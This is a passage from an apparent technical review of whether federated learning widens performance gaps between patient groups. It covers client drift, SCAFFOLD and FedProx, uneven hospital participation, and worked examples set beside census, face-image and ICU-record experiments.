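Large hospitals also dominate centralized training, so their dominance is not a bias that averaging adds. But not every federation weights hospitals by size. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a version that gives every client equal weight. In the earlier example of two hospitals with death rates of 10% and 30%, equal weights would raise the shared prediction from 0.14 to 0.20. The error would fall from 16 to 10 percentage points at the small hospital and rise from 4 to 10 at the large one. A study that compared this federation with an ordinary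 centralized model would wrongly attribute the change to averaging instead of the weights. Some methods for reducing bias change the weights on purpose.

### A worked example of client drift

Suppose that two hospitals with equal numbers of patients train a model with one parameter, w. Their losses are

F₁(w) = w²/2 and F₂(w) = 5(w − 1)²

Hospital 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and hospital 2's at w = 1, but hospital 2's loss rises ten times as fast as hospital 1's when w moves away from each hospital's best value. This could happen if w multiplies a measurement that varies more among hospital 2's patients, so that a wrong value of w causes larger errors there. The average loss is lowest at w = 10/11, or about 0.91, and centralized training would also end there.

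If each hospital trains its copy to completion, hospital 1 returns 0, hospital 2 returns 1, and the server averages them to 0.5. Further rounds give the same result. The server receives each hospital's best value but no information about how much the model's error at that hospital would rise at other values.

Shorter local training gives values in between. The table shows the value of w that FedAvg converges to if each local step changes w by 0.05 times the slope of the hospital's loss.

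| Local steps per round | Shared value of w | Loss at hospital 1 | Loss at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.413 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.329 | 0.179 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.186 | 0.764 |
| Until fully trained | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.250 |

Training with one step per round causes no distortion. With full local training, drift lowers hospital 1's loss from 0.41 to 0.125 but raises hospital 2's from 0.04 to 1.25, which triples the average loss from 0.23 to 0.69.

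A little drift narrows the gap between hospitals in this example. With five steps, the gap in loss falls from 0.37 to 0.15 because hospital 1, which the best shared model serves worse, gains from the move toward its own optimum. With more steps, a larger gap opens in the other direction. Which hospital is harmed depends on the data. If hospital 1 had the steeper loss instead, the best shared value would be 0.09, and full local training would harm hospital 1.

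Drift can also change the gap in loss between groups, even when both groups have the same loss within each hospital. Suppose this condition holds, and that 80% of group A attends hospital 1 and 80% of group B attends hospital 2. At the best shared value, the average loss is 0.34 for group A and 0.12 for group B. After full local training, it is 0.35 for group A and 1.03 for group B.

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved the general result for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped like those in the example. When hospitals take more than one local step per round, training generally settles on a model other than the best shared one, even if every hospital takes part and training involves no randomness. The exception is when all the hospitals have the same best model, which Pathak and Wainwright consider unrealistic.

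Smaller local steps reduce the distortion. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) shows that the end point depends on both the number and the size of these steps. In the example with five steps per round, cutting the step size from 0.05 to 0.005 moves the shared value from 0.81 to 0.90. Training is slower, though, because each step covers about a tenth of the distance.

### When drift matters

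To measure how drift slows training, Karimireddy and colleagues divided a public collection of handwritten characters among 100 clients. In the most extreme version, they sorted the images by label, so each client had only a few kinds of character. They then counted the rounds FedAvg needed to reach 50% accuracy with logistic regression.

| Local passes per round | Sorted | 10% shuffled, the rest sorted | Fully shuffled |
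|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | More than 1,000 | 18 | 4 |

Longer local training slowed FedAvg on fully sorted data but sped it up once clients had even 10% of their data in common. Real hospitals are probably closer to the second case, since most general hospitals see some patients with each common disease.

Drift was also less harmful with a small neural network. After 1,000 rounds on sorted data, FedAvg reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for training with one step per round. The one-step method might have caught up with more rounds, but a federation can run only a limited number. None of these tests measured gaps between groups.

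A model that misses the lowest training loss can still be close to the true relationship between the variables and the outcome, which is another reason not to overstate the problem. In *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx*, Su, Xu and Yang (2021) simulated linear regression with 100 variables and 25 clients, each holding 500 records. With 5 or 10 local steps per round, FedAvg never reached the lowest training loss, but its estimates were almost as accurate as with one step, and it needed only about a fifth or a tenth as many rounds.

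They also proved that FedAvg converges to the true relationship if all clients share it, even when they have different kinds of patients and amounts of data. When the relationships differ moderately, a client with little data can still gain from the common model. The proofs assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship. This may not hold in hospitals, and a model that is too simple can have a different best fit at each hospital even if the underlying biology is the same. Differences in labeling or treatment can also change the relationship itself. In the worked example, drift does so much damage because the hospitals' best values are far apart.

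### How SCAFFOLD and FedProx counter drift

SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, corrects every local step. Each hospital keeps an estimate cᵢ of the slope of its own loss, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, c. A local step with step size η is then

w ← w − η × (gᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c)

where gᵢ(w) is the slope that hospital i calculates from its own records. Subtracting cᵢ removes the pull toward the hospital's own optimum, and adding c replaces it with the pull of the whole federation.

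In the worked example, the slopes at the best shared value are +0.91 at hospital 1 and −0.91 at hospital 2, so they average to zero. Once the estimates are accurate, the corrected slope at this point is zero for both hospitals, so neither copy moves away however many steps it takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the same ideal correction, which makes all clients converge to one optimum. The correction requires each hospital to store its estimate between rounds and send a second set of numbers, the same size as the model.

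FedProx, from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, instead holds each copy close to the current shared model. Hospital k minimizes

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) × ‖w − wᵗ‖²

where wᵗ is the shared model at the start of the round and μ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. If both hospitals in the example minimize this fully in each round, the shared value settles at 0.65 with μ = 1, 0.85 with μ = 10 and 0.90 with μ = 100. FedProx thus reduces the distortion without removing it, as Pathak and Wainwright also proved. A stronger penalty brings the result closer to 0.91 but slows training.

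Li and colleagues report that FedProx improved accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg on very heterogeneous data. However, FedProx also used partly finished work from slow clients, which FedAvg discarded. In the handwriting test on sorted data, Karimireddy and colleagues found that, with five local passes, SCAFFOLD reached the target in 152 rounds and FedAvg in 428, while FedProx did not reach it within 1,000. They had fixed FedProx's μ at 1, and tuning it might have helped.

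Removing drift does not make a model fair, because at best it leaves the gap that centralized training would have produced. In the worked example, SCAFFOLD would restore the best shared value, at which hospital 1's loss is 0.41. Chang and Shokri found that SCAFFOLD and FedProx produced a pattern of group gaps similar to FedAvg's, which suggests that drift was not the only cause of the gaps in their experiments.

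### Hospitals that miss rounds

In a federation, a hospital influences the model only in the rounds it joins, whereas a centralized model uses each hospital's records throughout training. *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024) illustrates the problem using two equally weighted clients whose losses are equally steep and whose best values are 0 and 100, so the best shared value is 50.

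Suppose hospital 1 joins every round and hospital 2 joins half of them at random. When both take part, the shared model moves toward 50, and when only hospital 1 does, it moves toward 0. In the long run, its expected value is 25. Limiting each hospital to one local step per round prevents drift but does not change this result. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) uses the same two clients and finds that the result is far from 50 for most combinations of participation rates.

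The server can compensate if it knows how often each hospital takes part, an approach that *Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* (2023) discusses. In this example, it could always give hospital 1's update a weight of one half, and give hospital 2's update a weight of one, double the usual one half, whenever hospital 2 takes part. The expected value would then return to 50. But if a hospital rarely takes part, its weight has to be very large, and a single unusual update could distort the model.

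Uneven participation is a bigger problem for phones than for hospitals. *FedeRage* (2026) describes a severe case in which three of five clients join with probability 0.3 and the other two with probability 0.05. FedAvg fits the frequent participants and performs poorly for the rare ones. Hospitals could face a similar problem if the server discards late updates. Li and colleagues warn that this can bias training when the slow clients have distinctive data. Hospitals often lack powerful computers, according to *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (2023). If the slowest ones mainly treat poorer or minority patients, a deadline for updates would reduce those patients' influence on the model.

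### Hospitals that lack a measurement

FedAvg requires every hospital to train the same model, but hospitals do not all record the same variables. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* reviewed 89 papers that proposed new methods, and 80 of them considered only the case in which every site has the same variables. Only two papers filled in missing values, and those also dropped variables with many values missing. Almost none checked whether variables were comparable across sites. The review does not report how this affects gaps between groups, so the concern that it adds bias is an inference.

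Suppose the severity of an illness is the sum of two blood measurements, creatinine and urea, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8. Hospital 1 measures both, so its best linear model gives each a weight of 1. Hospital 2 does not measure urea and enters the average value, 0, for every patient. Its best weight for creatinine is 1.8, because creatinine also partly predicts the missing urea value.

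The missing test therefore gives the two hospitals different best models, which is the condition for drift. With the hospitals weighted equally and full local training, FedAvg settles on coefficients of 1.4 for creatinine and 1 for urea. A centralized model trained on the same records, zeros included, would use 1.59 and 0.53. Compared with that model, FedAvg raises the avoidable squared error from 0.12 to 0.16 at hospital 1 and by more, from 0.04 to 0.16, at hospital 2, which lacks the test.

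Better estimates of the missing values would solve the problem. If hospital 2 replaces each missing urea value with 0.8 times the patient's creatinine value instead of zero, weights of 1 and 1 are best at both hospitals, and drift disappears. But hospital 2 has no urea measurements to learn this rule from. With pooled records, a developer could learn it from hospital 1's patients. In a federation, hospital 1 would have to calculate the rule and share it, and the rule would help only if urea and creatinine are related in the same way at hospital 2.

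### Fairness overall and at every hospital

Drift, missed rounds and missing tests affect which model a federation produces. Any shared model, including a centralized one, also has limits on how fair it can be. These limits matter more in a federation because each hospital can directly correct only the gaps it sees in its own data.

Hamman and Dutta proved that fairness within each hospital guarantees fairness overall if and only if there is no redundant disparity, the part of the overall gap that arises because groups attend different hospitals. There is none if every hospital has the same mix of groups, but this is rarely true in practice.

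Their main results cover two patient groups, yes-or-no predictions and demographic parity (equal shares flagged in each group). Even a perfect model can satisfy demographic parity at each hospital but not overall. Suppose that 30% of patients at hospital 1 and 10% at hospital 2 have a disease, regardless of group, and that most of group A attends hospital 1 while most of group B attends hospital 2. A perfect model would flag 30% of each group at hospital 1 and 10% of each group at hospital 2, so it would flag more of group A overall. To satisfy demographic parity both overall and at each hospital, the model would have to flag the same share of patients at both hospitals. If it flagged 20%, it would be wrong about at least 10% of patients at each hospital.

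Under equalized odds, which compares error rates, a perfect model avoids this conflict because it satisfies the criterion everywhere. Hamman and Dutta note that their measures extend to equalized odds. Real models make mistakes, so they can still face the conflict. In the earlier example with overall detection rates of 84% and 66%, the model already treats both groups alike within each hospital. The federation can therefore close the group gap only by closing the hospital gap or by treating the groups differently inside a hospital.

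In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much accuracy a model loses when it must satisfy both local and global fairness requirements. Their method trains a model with FedAvg and then has each client randomly change some predictions for each group. They tested it on 10,000 skin images with four diagnoses, divided among five clients by patient age, and measured the largest difference between men and women in the rate of correct diagnosis.

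| Method | Accuracy | Average gap within clients | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 75.4% | 0.421 | 0.198 |
| Corrected overall only | 74.9% | 0.241 | 0.048 |
| Corrected within clients only | 69.5% | 0.116 | 0.161 |
| Corrected both ways | 69.4% | 0.113 | 0.056 |

Correcting the gaps within clients caused nearly all the loss of accuracy. Some of those gaps may have arisen by chance, because each client had far fewer images than the whole federation. The loss also grew as men and women became less evenly distributed across clients. Reducing both gaps from 0.30 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value when women made up 40% of every client's patients, and by 8.1% when their share ranged from 10% to 90%. These figures may overstate the smallest possible loss, because Duan and colleagues' simplified calculation excludes some achievable models.

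Letting hospitals use different versions of the model can reduce errors. *pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proved that hospitals can need different models to satisfy demographic parity even when the same rule determines who is ill everywhere. Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and that a model can identify them perfectly. Under demographic parity, a hospital where 80% of patients are from group A makes the fewest errors by flagging 30% of both groups, which causes false alarms for 4% of its patients. A hospital where 80% are from group B does best by flagging 10% of both, which misses the disease in 4% of its patients. If both hospitals had to flag the same share, their error rates would average at least 10%. This argument does not apply to equalized odds, which the perfect model would already satisfy.

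### When hospitals enforce fairness separately

Hospitals could each train a fair model and then combine the models' predictions, without any rounds of federated training. Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, compared this approach with FedAvg in which each client enforces fairness on its own data, and with centralized training under one fairness requirement for everyone.

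Combining separately trained models can provably leave a gap between two groups in the share of patients flagged that no choice of local fairness limits will remove. A model that flags equal shares of both groups at one hospital may flag unequal shares at another, where the groups' measurements have a different distribution. In one example with two clients and equal numbers from both groups at each, the gap cannot fall below about 0.21. FedAvg with local fairness limits can achieve a smaller gap because it trains one model to meet every client's limit on that client's own patients. This advantage exists with only two clients and unlimited data, so it does not come from a larger sample.

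Centralized training can do better still when the mix of groups differs between clients. For some patient distributions, it can remove the overall gap when FedAvg with local limits cannot, though Zeng and colleagues stress that this is not true of all distributions. In their numerical examples, the centralized model's advantage grew as the mix of groups at the two clients diverged.

The proofs concern demographic parity and assume clients of equal size, two groups, a single continuous measurement, and the same relationship between that measurement and the outcome everywhere. The proof that FedAvg beats separately trained models also assumes the same mix of groups at every client. Hospitals do not meet all of these conditions, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. The analysis also assumes that FedAvg finds the best model that satisfies the local limits, which leaves out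 client drift.

The assumption of unlimited data is especially unrealistic for hospitals. When groups are small, a measured gap may be due entirely to chance. A hospital that enforces equal detection rates on its own records would often adjust its model to remove such a gap, and so create a real one.

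## Census and face-image experiments that separate pooling from averaging

In theory, averaging can widen a gap between groups, but theory does not show how often this happens with real data. Chang and Shokri measured the effect in several tasks besides the income predictions described earlier. Other researchers cite their results as evidence that federated learning amplifies bias, but nearly all of the data come from outside medicine.

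### Seven gaps under three kinds of training

In the census experiments, each of the 51 state-level clients had 1,000 training records. Small neural networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had a job, or had public health insurance. Chang and Shokri call the insurance task "Health", but it does not measure illness. The inputs included sex and nine categories of race. In federated training, every client made one pass through its records in every round.

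A fourth task used CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The networks predicted whether the person in each photograph was young, and the researchers compared the results for men and women. The researchers divided the images among the clients at random, so the clients differed only by chance.

The table shows the equalized odds difference, measured on each client's own test records and averaged over clients and five training runs. The last two columns give the pooling and averaging effects, with standard errors in parentheses. These errors are calculated from the published standard deviations, assuming the runs are independent.

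| Task and groups | Local | Centralized | Federated | Pooling effect | Averaging effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 | +0.031 (0.014) | +0.021 (0.014) |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 | −0.028 (0.013) | +0.036 (0.011) |
| Insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 | −0.008 (0.002) | −0.005 (0.002) |
| Insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 | −0.056 (0.011) | −0.009 (0.013) |
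| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 | −0.033 (0.003) | 0.000 (0.003) |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 | −0.131 (0.011) | −0.006 (0.005) |
| CelebA age, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 | +0.003 (0.012) | +0.042 (0.012) |

Federated training narrowed all four gaps for insurance and employment compared with local training, almost entirely because of pooling. It widened the gaps between men and women for income and CelebA and barely changed the racial gap for income.

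With only five runs, chance could easily produce an effect smaller than about 2.5 standard errors. By that standard, averaging clearly widened two of the seven gaps, income by race and CelebA. The effect for income by race is only slightly larger than the variation between individual runs, but a mean of five runs is more stable than a single run. The other five effects are not clearly different from zero.

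Chang and Shokri emphasize that federated learning widened the income gap between men and women by 35%. About 60% of that increase (0.031 of 0.052) came from pooling, so a centralized model would also have had a wider gap than the local models. One possible reason is that the local models were less accurate (73.8%, compared with 78.7% for the centralized model) and may have learned the relationship between sex and income less consistently.

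The choice of measure changes which effects clearly exceed their standard errors. The demographic parity gap for income by sex was 0.167 with local training, 0.203 with centralized training and 0.217 with federated training. Pooling again accounts for most of the increase, but here the pooling and averaging effects are both more than three times their standard errors. For CelebA, the averaging effect falls to 0.015, about the same as its standard error.

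### How bias spreads between clients

Behind these averages, results differed widely between clients. On the income task, federation tended to produce a fairer model for clients whose local models had wide gaps and a less fair one for clients whose local gaps were narrow. Chang and Shokri found strong correlations between a client's local gap and its fairness benefit, defined as the local gap minus the federated gap.

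That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the local gap is part of both quantities. If local and federated gaps were unrelated across clients but varied equally, the correlation would still be about 0.71, or about 0.89 if the federated gaps varied half as much. A client whose local gap is large by chance will also probably appear to benefit from any other model.

A more direct test measured each client's influence on the others. In every round, the researchers removed one client's update from the average and recalculated the gap on another client's test records. The influence of client i on client j is the sum of these changes:

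influence of i on j = Σₜ [gap at j without i's update in round t − gap at j with it]

A positive value means that client i's updates narrowed the gap at client j. Clients with wide local gaps tended to have a negative influence on other clients, and those with narrow gaps tended to have a positive one. The harmful influence of the five most biased clients accumulated throughout training.

This is good evidence that clients' updates affect fairness for other clients in the federation. It does not show how the final model would have changed if a biased client had been left out, because each round started from an average that included every client.

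The researchers then measured how much the income model relied on sex. They used integrated gradients, which divides a prediction among the input variables according to how much each contributed. Being male raised the predicted chance of a high income and being female lowered it, while other variables contributed similarly for both groups. At the most biased client, the federated model relied on sex less than the local model but more than the centralized model.

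The network had 104 parameters connected directly to the sex variable, about 6% of its 1,792 parameters. Local training at biased clients made these parameters larger, and averaging passed part of the increase on to everyone else. Chang and Shokri multiplied the 104 parameters by different factors after training, with the following results:

| Factor | Equalized odds difference | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
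|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 77.9% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.198 | 0.217 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 67% |

Rescaling other parameters in the same layer made little difference to the gap.

The experiment confirms that the model's direct use of sex produced most of the gap. But Chang and Shokri chose these parameters because they process the sex variable, so shrinking them is close to deleting that variable. Doing so would probably also narrow the gap in a centralized model that relied on sex. If the model inferred sex or race from other variables, the gap would be harder to trace to particular parameters. Chang and Shokri leave that case, which includes medical images, to future work.

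The gap may also depend heavily on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, were similar for men and women. When two groups have nearly the same curve, using a different threshold for each can bring their true and false positive rates close together without retraining the model.

### Whether averaging itself adds the bias

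Chang and Shokri conclude that the bias "is due to the algorithm", because the centralized and federated models learned from the same data. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the broader claim that federated learning algorithms have "an intrinsic propensity" to add bias. The table does not support this general claim, because averaging did not clearly worsen any of the four insurance and employment gaps.

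Evidence that bias spreads between clients does not show that averaging increases bias overall. Suppose two equally weighted clients train linear models in which being male raises a person's score by 0.8 at client 1 and 0.2 at client 2. Averaging the models gives an effect of 0.5 at both. Client 1 becomes less biased and client 2 more biased, but the average effect across the clients is 0.5 both before and after.

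If client 2's model instead lowered men's scores by 0.2, the shared effect would be 0.3, and the average size of the effect would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. *FADE* (Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of cancellation mathematically and in experiments with linear and nonlinear models. It finds that clients with opposing biases can produce a fairer model overall.

In the linear example, averaging cannot increase the average size of the effect, because positive and negative effects cancel. Neural networks are not linear, so averaging might still amplify their bias. But the linear result means that an increase in the average gap needs some explanation beyond bias spreading from one client to another. Biased clients' records would also influence a centralized model, and Chang and Shokri did not measure that influence for comparison.

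Differences between clients are one possible explanation. Among the census tasks, only the income task showed signs of harm from averaging, and the mix of groups varied more between states in the income data than in the insurance and employment data. The CelebA result does not fit this explanation because its clients had random samples of the same images.

Client drift is another possibility, which the researchers' tests of other federated algorithms help to assess. The table gives their results for income.

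| Training method | Accuracy | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 78.7% | 0.478 | 0.177 |
| FedAvg | 78.5% | 0.514 | 0.198 |
| FedProx | 78.3% | 0.515 | 0.199 |
| Mime | 78.6% | 0.521 | 0.200 |
| SCAFFOLD | 69.5% | 0.406 | 0.099 |

FedProx limits drift, and Mime is designed to imitate centralized training, but both produced almost the same gaps as FedAvg, which suggests that drift was not the main cause. SCAFFOLD's gaps were smaller, but it was less accurate than even the local models, and its racial gap had a standard deviation of 0.213 across runs. It probably failed to train properly, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of removing drift.

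The amount of training may matter more. With batches of 32 records, one pass through all 51,000 census records gives the centralized model about 1,600 successive updates. In the same pass, each client's copy receives only about 32 updates before the server averages the copies. The federated model might therefore have needed more rounds or a different learning rate to reach a similar result. But its reliance on sex barely changed after the first 100 rounds, so more rounds alone might not have helped.

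For insurance and employment, the researchers also used a learning rate of 0.001 for the centralized models and 0.1 for the federated models, which makes the averaging effects on those two tasks hard to interpret. The centralized and federated models had matching rates for income and for CelebA. On CelebA, though, the federated model was more accurate than the centralized one (86.3% against 85.2%), so the centralized settings may not have been the best available.

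Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, discuss how models with nearly identical performance can treat groups differently, depending on incidental choices such as the random seed or the learning rate. Running five seeds varies only one of these choices. A stronger test of the algorithm would tune each method separately and check whether the averaging effect remained across many reasonable settings.

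### Later studies of individual clients

The closest thing to a replication is *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025). They again used the states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients and predicted income, but measured demographic disparity, the largest difference between one group and everyone else in the share who receive a given prediction. For most clients, FedAvg produced greater disparity by both sex and race than the clients' own local models.

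This supports the finding that joining a federation can make predictions less equal, but it cannot confirm that averaging is the cause, because there was no centralized model to compare against. The researchers also removed selected records from 31 clients so that every client had a disparity above 0.09. The local models in the main comparison were built from decision trees, so the type of model may explain part of the difference, although local logistic regression gave similar results.

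The result also changed with the definition of the groups. The comparison above divided people into white and other. A second dataset used five racial categories and had different records removed. There, federated training slightly reduced racial disparity overall, but small groups, particularly people in the "other" category, more often had the largest disparity at a client, though some of that shift could be noise.

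Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) asked in *Benefits of the Federation?* whether clients gain when the federation tries to correct bias. They selected 20 states, with up to 20,000 training records each, and removed records so that ten had a large disparity by sex and the other ten by marital status. The models did not receive sex, marital status or race as inputs. They then tried to reduce one of the two disparities with three federated methods.

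Clients with a large disparity by sex consistently benefited when the federation corrected for sex. When it corrected for the other attribute, a client's main disparity was often larger than with an ordinary local model. This resembles the uneven pattern in Chang and Shokri's experiments, even though these models had no parameters connected directly to sex.

The results are not entirely consistent, however. When Corbucci and colleagues compared the two federations directly, clients with a large disparity by sex often did better in the federation that corrected for marital status. They suggest that the relationship between sex and marital status may explain this, but they did not test it.

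Corbucci and colleagues also trained local models with their own fairness correction. Compared with these stronger baselines, the federated model reduced disparity for only some clients, and more clients gained accuracy than fairness. They therefore recommend that clients compare a fair federated model with a fair local one. A client that uses an uncorrected local model for the comparison may credit the federation with a benefit the client could have achieved alone. The study included neither ordinary FedAvg nor centralized training, so it cannot separate the effects of pooling, averaging and correction.

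Research on language models also shows why the spread of bias and its amplification need separate tests. In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues gave training text containing stereotypes to some of their three clients. They measured how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and how far that percentage was from the neutral value of 50.

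For LLaMA 3, the distance was 18.24 points when FedAvg used three clients with clean text and 21.06 when one of the three had stereotyped text, so one client could influence the shared model. When all the text contained stereotypes, ordinary training of the whole model gave 21.22 points and FedAvg gave 20.29, so the federated model was slightly less biased. These scores measure stereotyped language, not unequal accuracy for different groups.

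### From states to hospitals

The most useful result for hospitals is that an average across clients can hide those for which the shared model is less fair than their own. A hospital whose own model has a small gap has more reason to check the shared model on its own patients before switching to it. Hospital data can show whether the same pattern occurs in hospitals. If the shared model is less fair to a hospital's patients, the hospital faces the same problem whether pooling or averaging caused it.

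The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. All the census clients had the same number of training records, recorded the same variables and took part in every round. Hospitals may differ in all three respects, which could make averaging more harmful than it was for the states. Pooling could also help less than it did in these experiments if each hospital has far more than 1,000 records, because its local model would already be more accurate.

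A gap also means something different in a clinical model than in the census and face-image experiments. Sex can be a legitimate predictor of disease, so reducing its influence on a clinical model could make predictions worse for both men and women. A hospital would need to check each group's error rates before treating a model's use of sex as a fault.

Chang and Shokri also ran one small clinical test with skin images from four medical centers. Each center had 1,500 training images, and they measured the difference in diagnostic accuracy between men and women. The table shows their results averaged over the four centers.

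| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 77.9% | 0.029 |
| Centralized | 78.8% | 0.040 |
| Federated | 67.3% | 0.075 |

The pooling effect is +0.011 and the averaging effect is +0.035. The federated model's wider gap may reflect a model that had not trained properly, which weakens what otherwise looks like the strongest evidence yet that averaging amplifies bias in medicine. The federated model was less accurate than the local model at every center, and its accuracy at each one had a standard deviation of 11 or 12 percentage points across four runs. The researchers suggest that client drift made training slow and unstable. A hospital that tested the model would have rejected it for its accuracy alone.

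## Experiments on hospital records

In most experiments on hospital records, gaps between patient groups were smaller with federated training than with local training. Few of these experiments measured the same gaps in a centralized model, so they provide less evidence about the averaging effect.

In most of these experiments, models predict deaths using data from two public databases. eICU covers 208 US hospitals, so researchers can treat each hospital as a client. MIMIC covers only the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so researchers have to divide its patients among simulated clients.

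Three studies report results by race. *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records* (Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2023) combines federated learning with methods for reducing bias. *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether hospitals do better with their own versions of the shared model. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) compares seven federated algorithms with centralized training.

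| Study | Data and clients | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poulain and colleagues | Synthetic patients, five varied states | Local | Standard deviation of true positive rate across races | 0.225 local, 0.064 FedAvg |
| Poulain and colleagues | MIMIC-III, five uneven clients | Local | Same | 0.110 local, 0.049 FedAvg |
| Wang and colleagues | eICU, 42 hospitals | Local | Equalized odds difference by race | 0.694 local, 0.262 FedAvg, 0.274 personalized |
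| Wang and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, 20 simulated clients | Local | Same | 0.547 local, 0.420 FedAvg, 0.478 personalized |
| Tertulino and colleagues | eICU, 49 hospitals | Centralized | AUC | 0.819 federated (0.800 to 0.846 across races), 0.818 centralized |

Gap sizes are not comparable between studies because the studies measure them differently. For example, a standard deviation across groups is never more than half the largest difference between them.

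### Synthetic states and a divided hospital

Poulain and colleagues created two federations of synthetic patients with Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories. One had the five most populous US states as clients. The other had Maine, Mississippi, Hawaii, New Mexico and Alaska, whose populations differ much more. The researchers also divided MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC, among five clients, once at random and once unevenly. In the uneven split, three clients had no Hispanic patients.

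The models used diagnoses, medications and procedures to predict death. In the table, the first number in each cell is the "spread", the standard deviation of the true positive rate across five racial and ethnic groups. The second is the true positive rate for the worst-served group.

| Federation | Local | FedAvg | FairFed | New weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous states | 0.184; 0.368 | 0.102; 0.441 | 0.066; 0.509 | 0.052; 0.502 |
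| Varied states | 0.225; 0.258 | 0.064; 0.572 | 0.042; 0.062 | 0.031; 0.639 |
| MIMIC-III, random | 0.088; 0.631 | 0.051; 0.689 | 0.035; 0.749 | 0.034; 0.734 |
| MIMIC-III, uneven | 0.110; 0.644 | 0.049; 0.735 | 0.034; 0.763 | 0.033; 0.784 |

The 0.062 for FairFed is almost certainly a misprint, because with a spread of only 0.042 it would mean that the model detected fewer than 20% of deaths in every group.

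FedAvg narrowed the spread between groups in all four federations. It also raised the worst-served group's rate each time and improved overall accuracy by 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points, so it did not narrow the gaps by making the model worse. The improvement was largest in the varied states, where some local models had very few minority patients to learn from. Maine, for example, had 26 of its federation's 1,252 Asian patients. This fits the argument for pooling, but the study had no centralized model for comparison, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from pooling data or from averaging models.

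The last two columns show methods that change the hospitals' weights to reduce bias. FairFed favors hospitals whose own gap is close to the gap across the federation. The new method, which Poulain and colleagues designed, favors hospitals with small gaps. After each round, the server calculates

new weight = old weight + β × (largest gap at any hospital − this hospital's gap)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Setting β to zero gives FedAvg. In the randomly divided MIMIC-III data, raising β from 0 to 2.5 cut the spread from 0.051 to 0.030, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 76.2%. At β = 5, both accuracy and fairness got worse, probably because the weights changed too sharply between rounds.

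In the varied states, the new method cut the spread by 0.194 compared with local training, and FedAvg alone achieved 0.161 of that. However, this was not ordinary FedAvg, because every model in the study, including the local ones, used adversarial debiasing. In this technique, a second network tries to predict a patient's race from the main network's internal representation, and the main network learns to prevent it. The main network minimizes

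(1 − α) × (loss for predicting death) − α × (loss for predicting race)

A client with no Hispanic patients cannot learn to remove information about them. Federated training may therefore have narrowed the gaps partly by making the debiasing work better. Hospitals that use FedAvg without debiasing might see a smaller benefit.

The researchers tested each local model on its own client's patients and combined the results as if they came from one test set, so differences between hospitals also show up as differences between racial groups. Suppose Hawaii's model detects 40% of deaths in every racial group and the other four states' models detect 60%. No state has a racial gap, but 83% of the federation's Asian patients live in Hawaii, compared with 3% of its Black patients. If deaths follow the same distribution, the combined detection rate is 43% for Asian patients and 59% for Black patients,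 and the spread across all five groups is 0.063.

A shared model that detected 60% of deaths in every state would remove this spread. Patients in Hawaii would benefit, but racial groups within each state would be treated no more equally than before.

The randomly divided MIMIC-III data largely avoids this problem because all the clients have similar patients, and the spread still fell from 0.088 to 0.051. Much of the remaining spread may be due to chance, because the data included 336 Asian and 422 Hispanic patients and each test used a fifth of them. Even if half of every group died and the model detected 70% of deaths in each, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 0.04.

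Neither data source resembles a federation of independent hospitals. One program generated all the synthetic patients, so the states probably differ in who lives there but not in how hospitals treat patients or record disease. The MIMIC-III clients share one hospital's staff, equipment and coding. Poulain and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether some clients were left worse off.

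### Personalized models in 42 hospitals

Wang and colleagues did look at individual hospitals, using the 42 in eICU with more than 100 deaths. They used data from the first 24 or 48 hours of each intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital. They then repeated the experiment with 69,609 stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of MIMIC, which they divided among 20 clients with deliberately different data.

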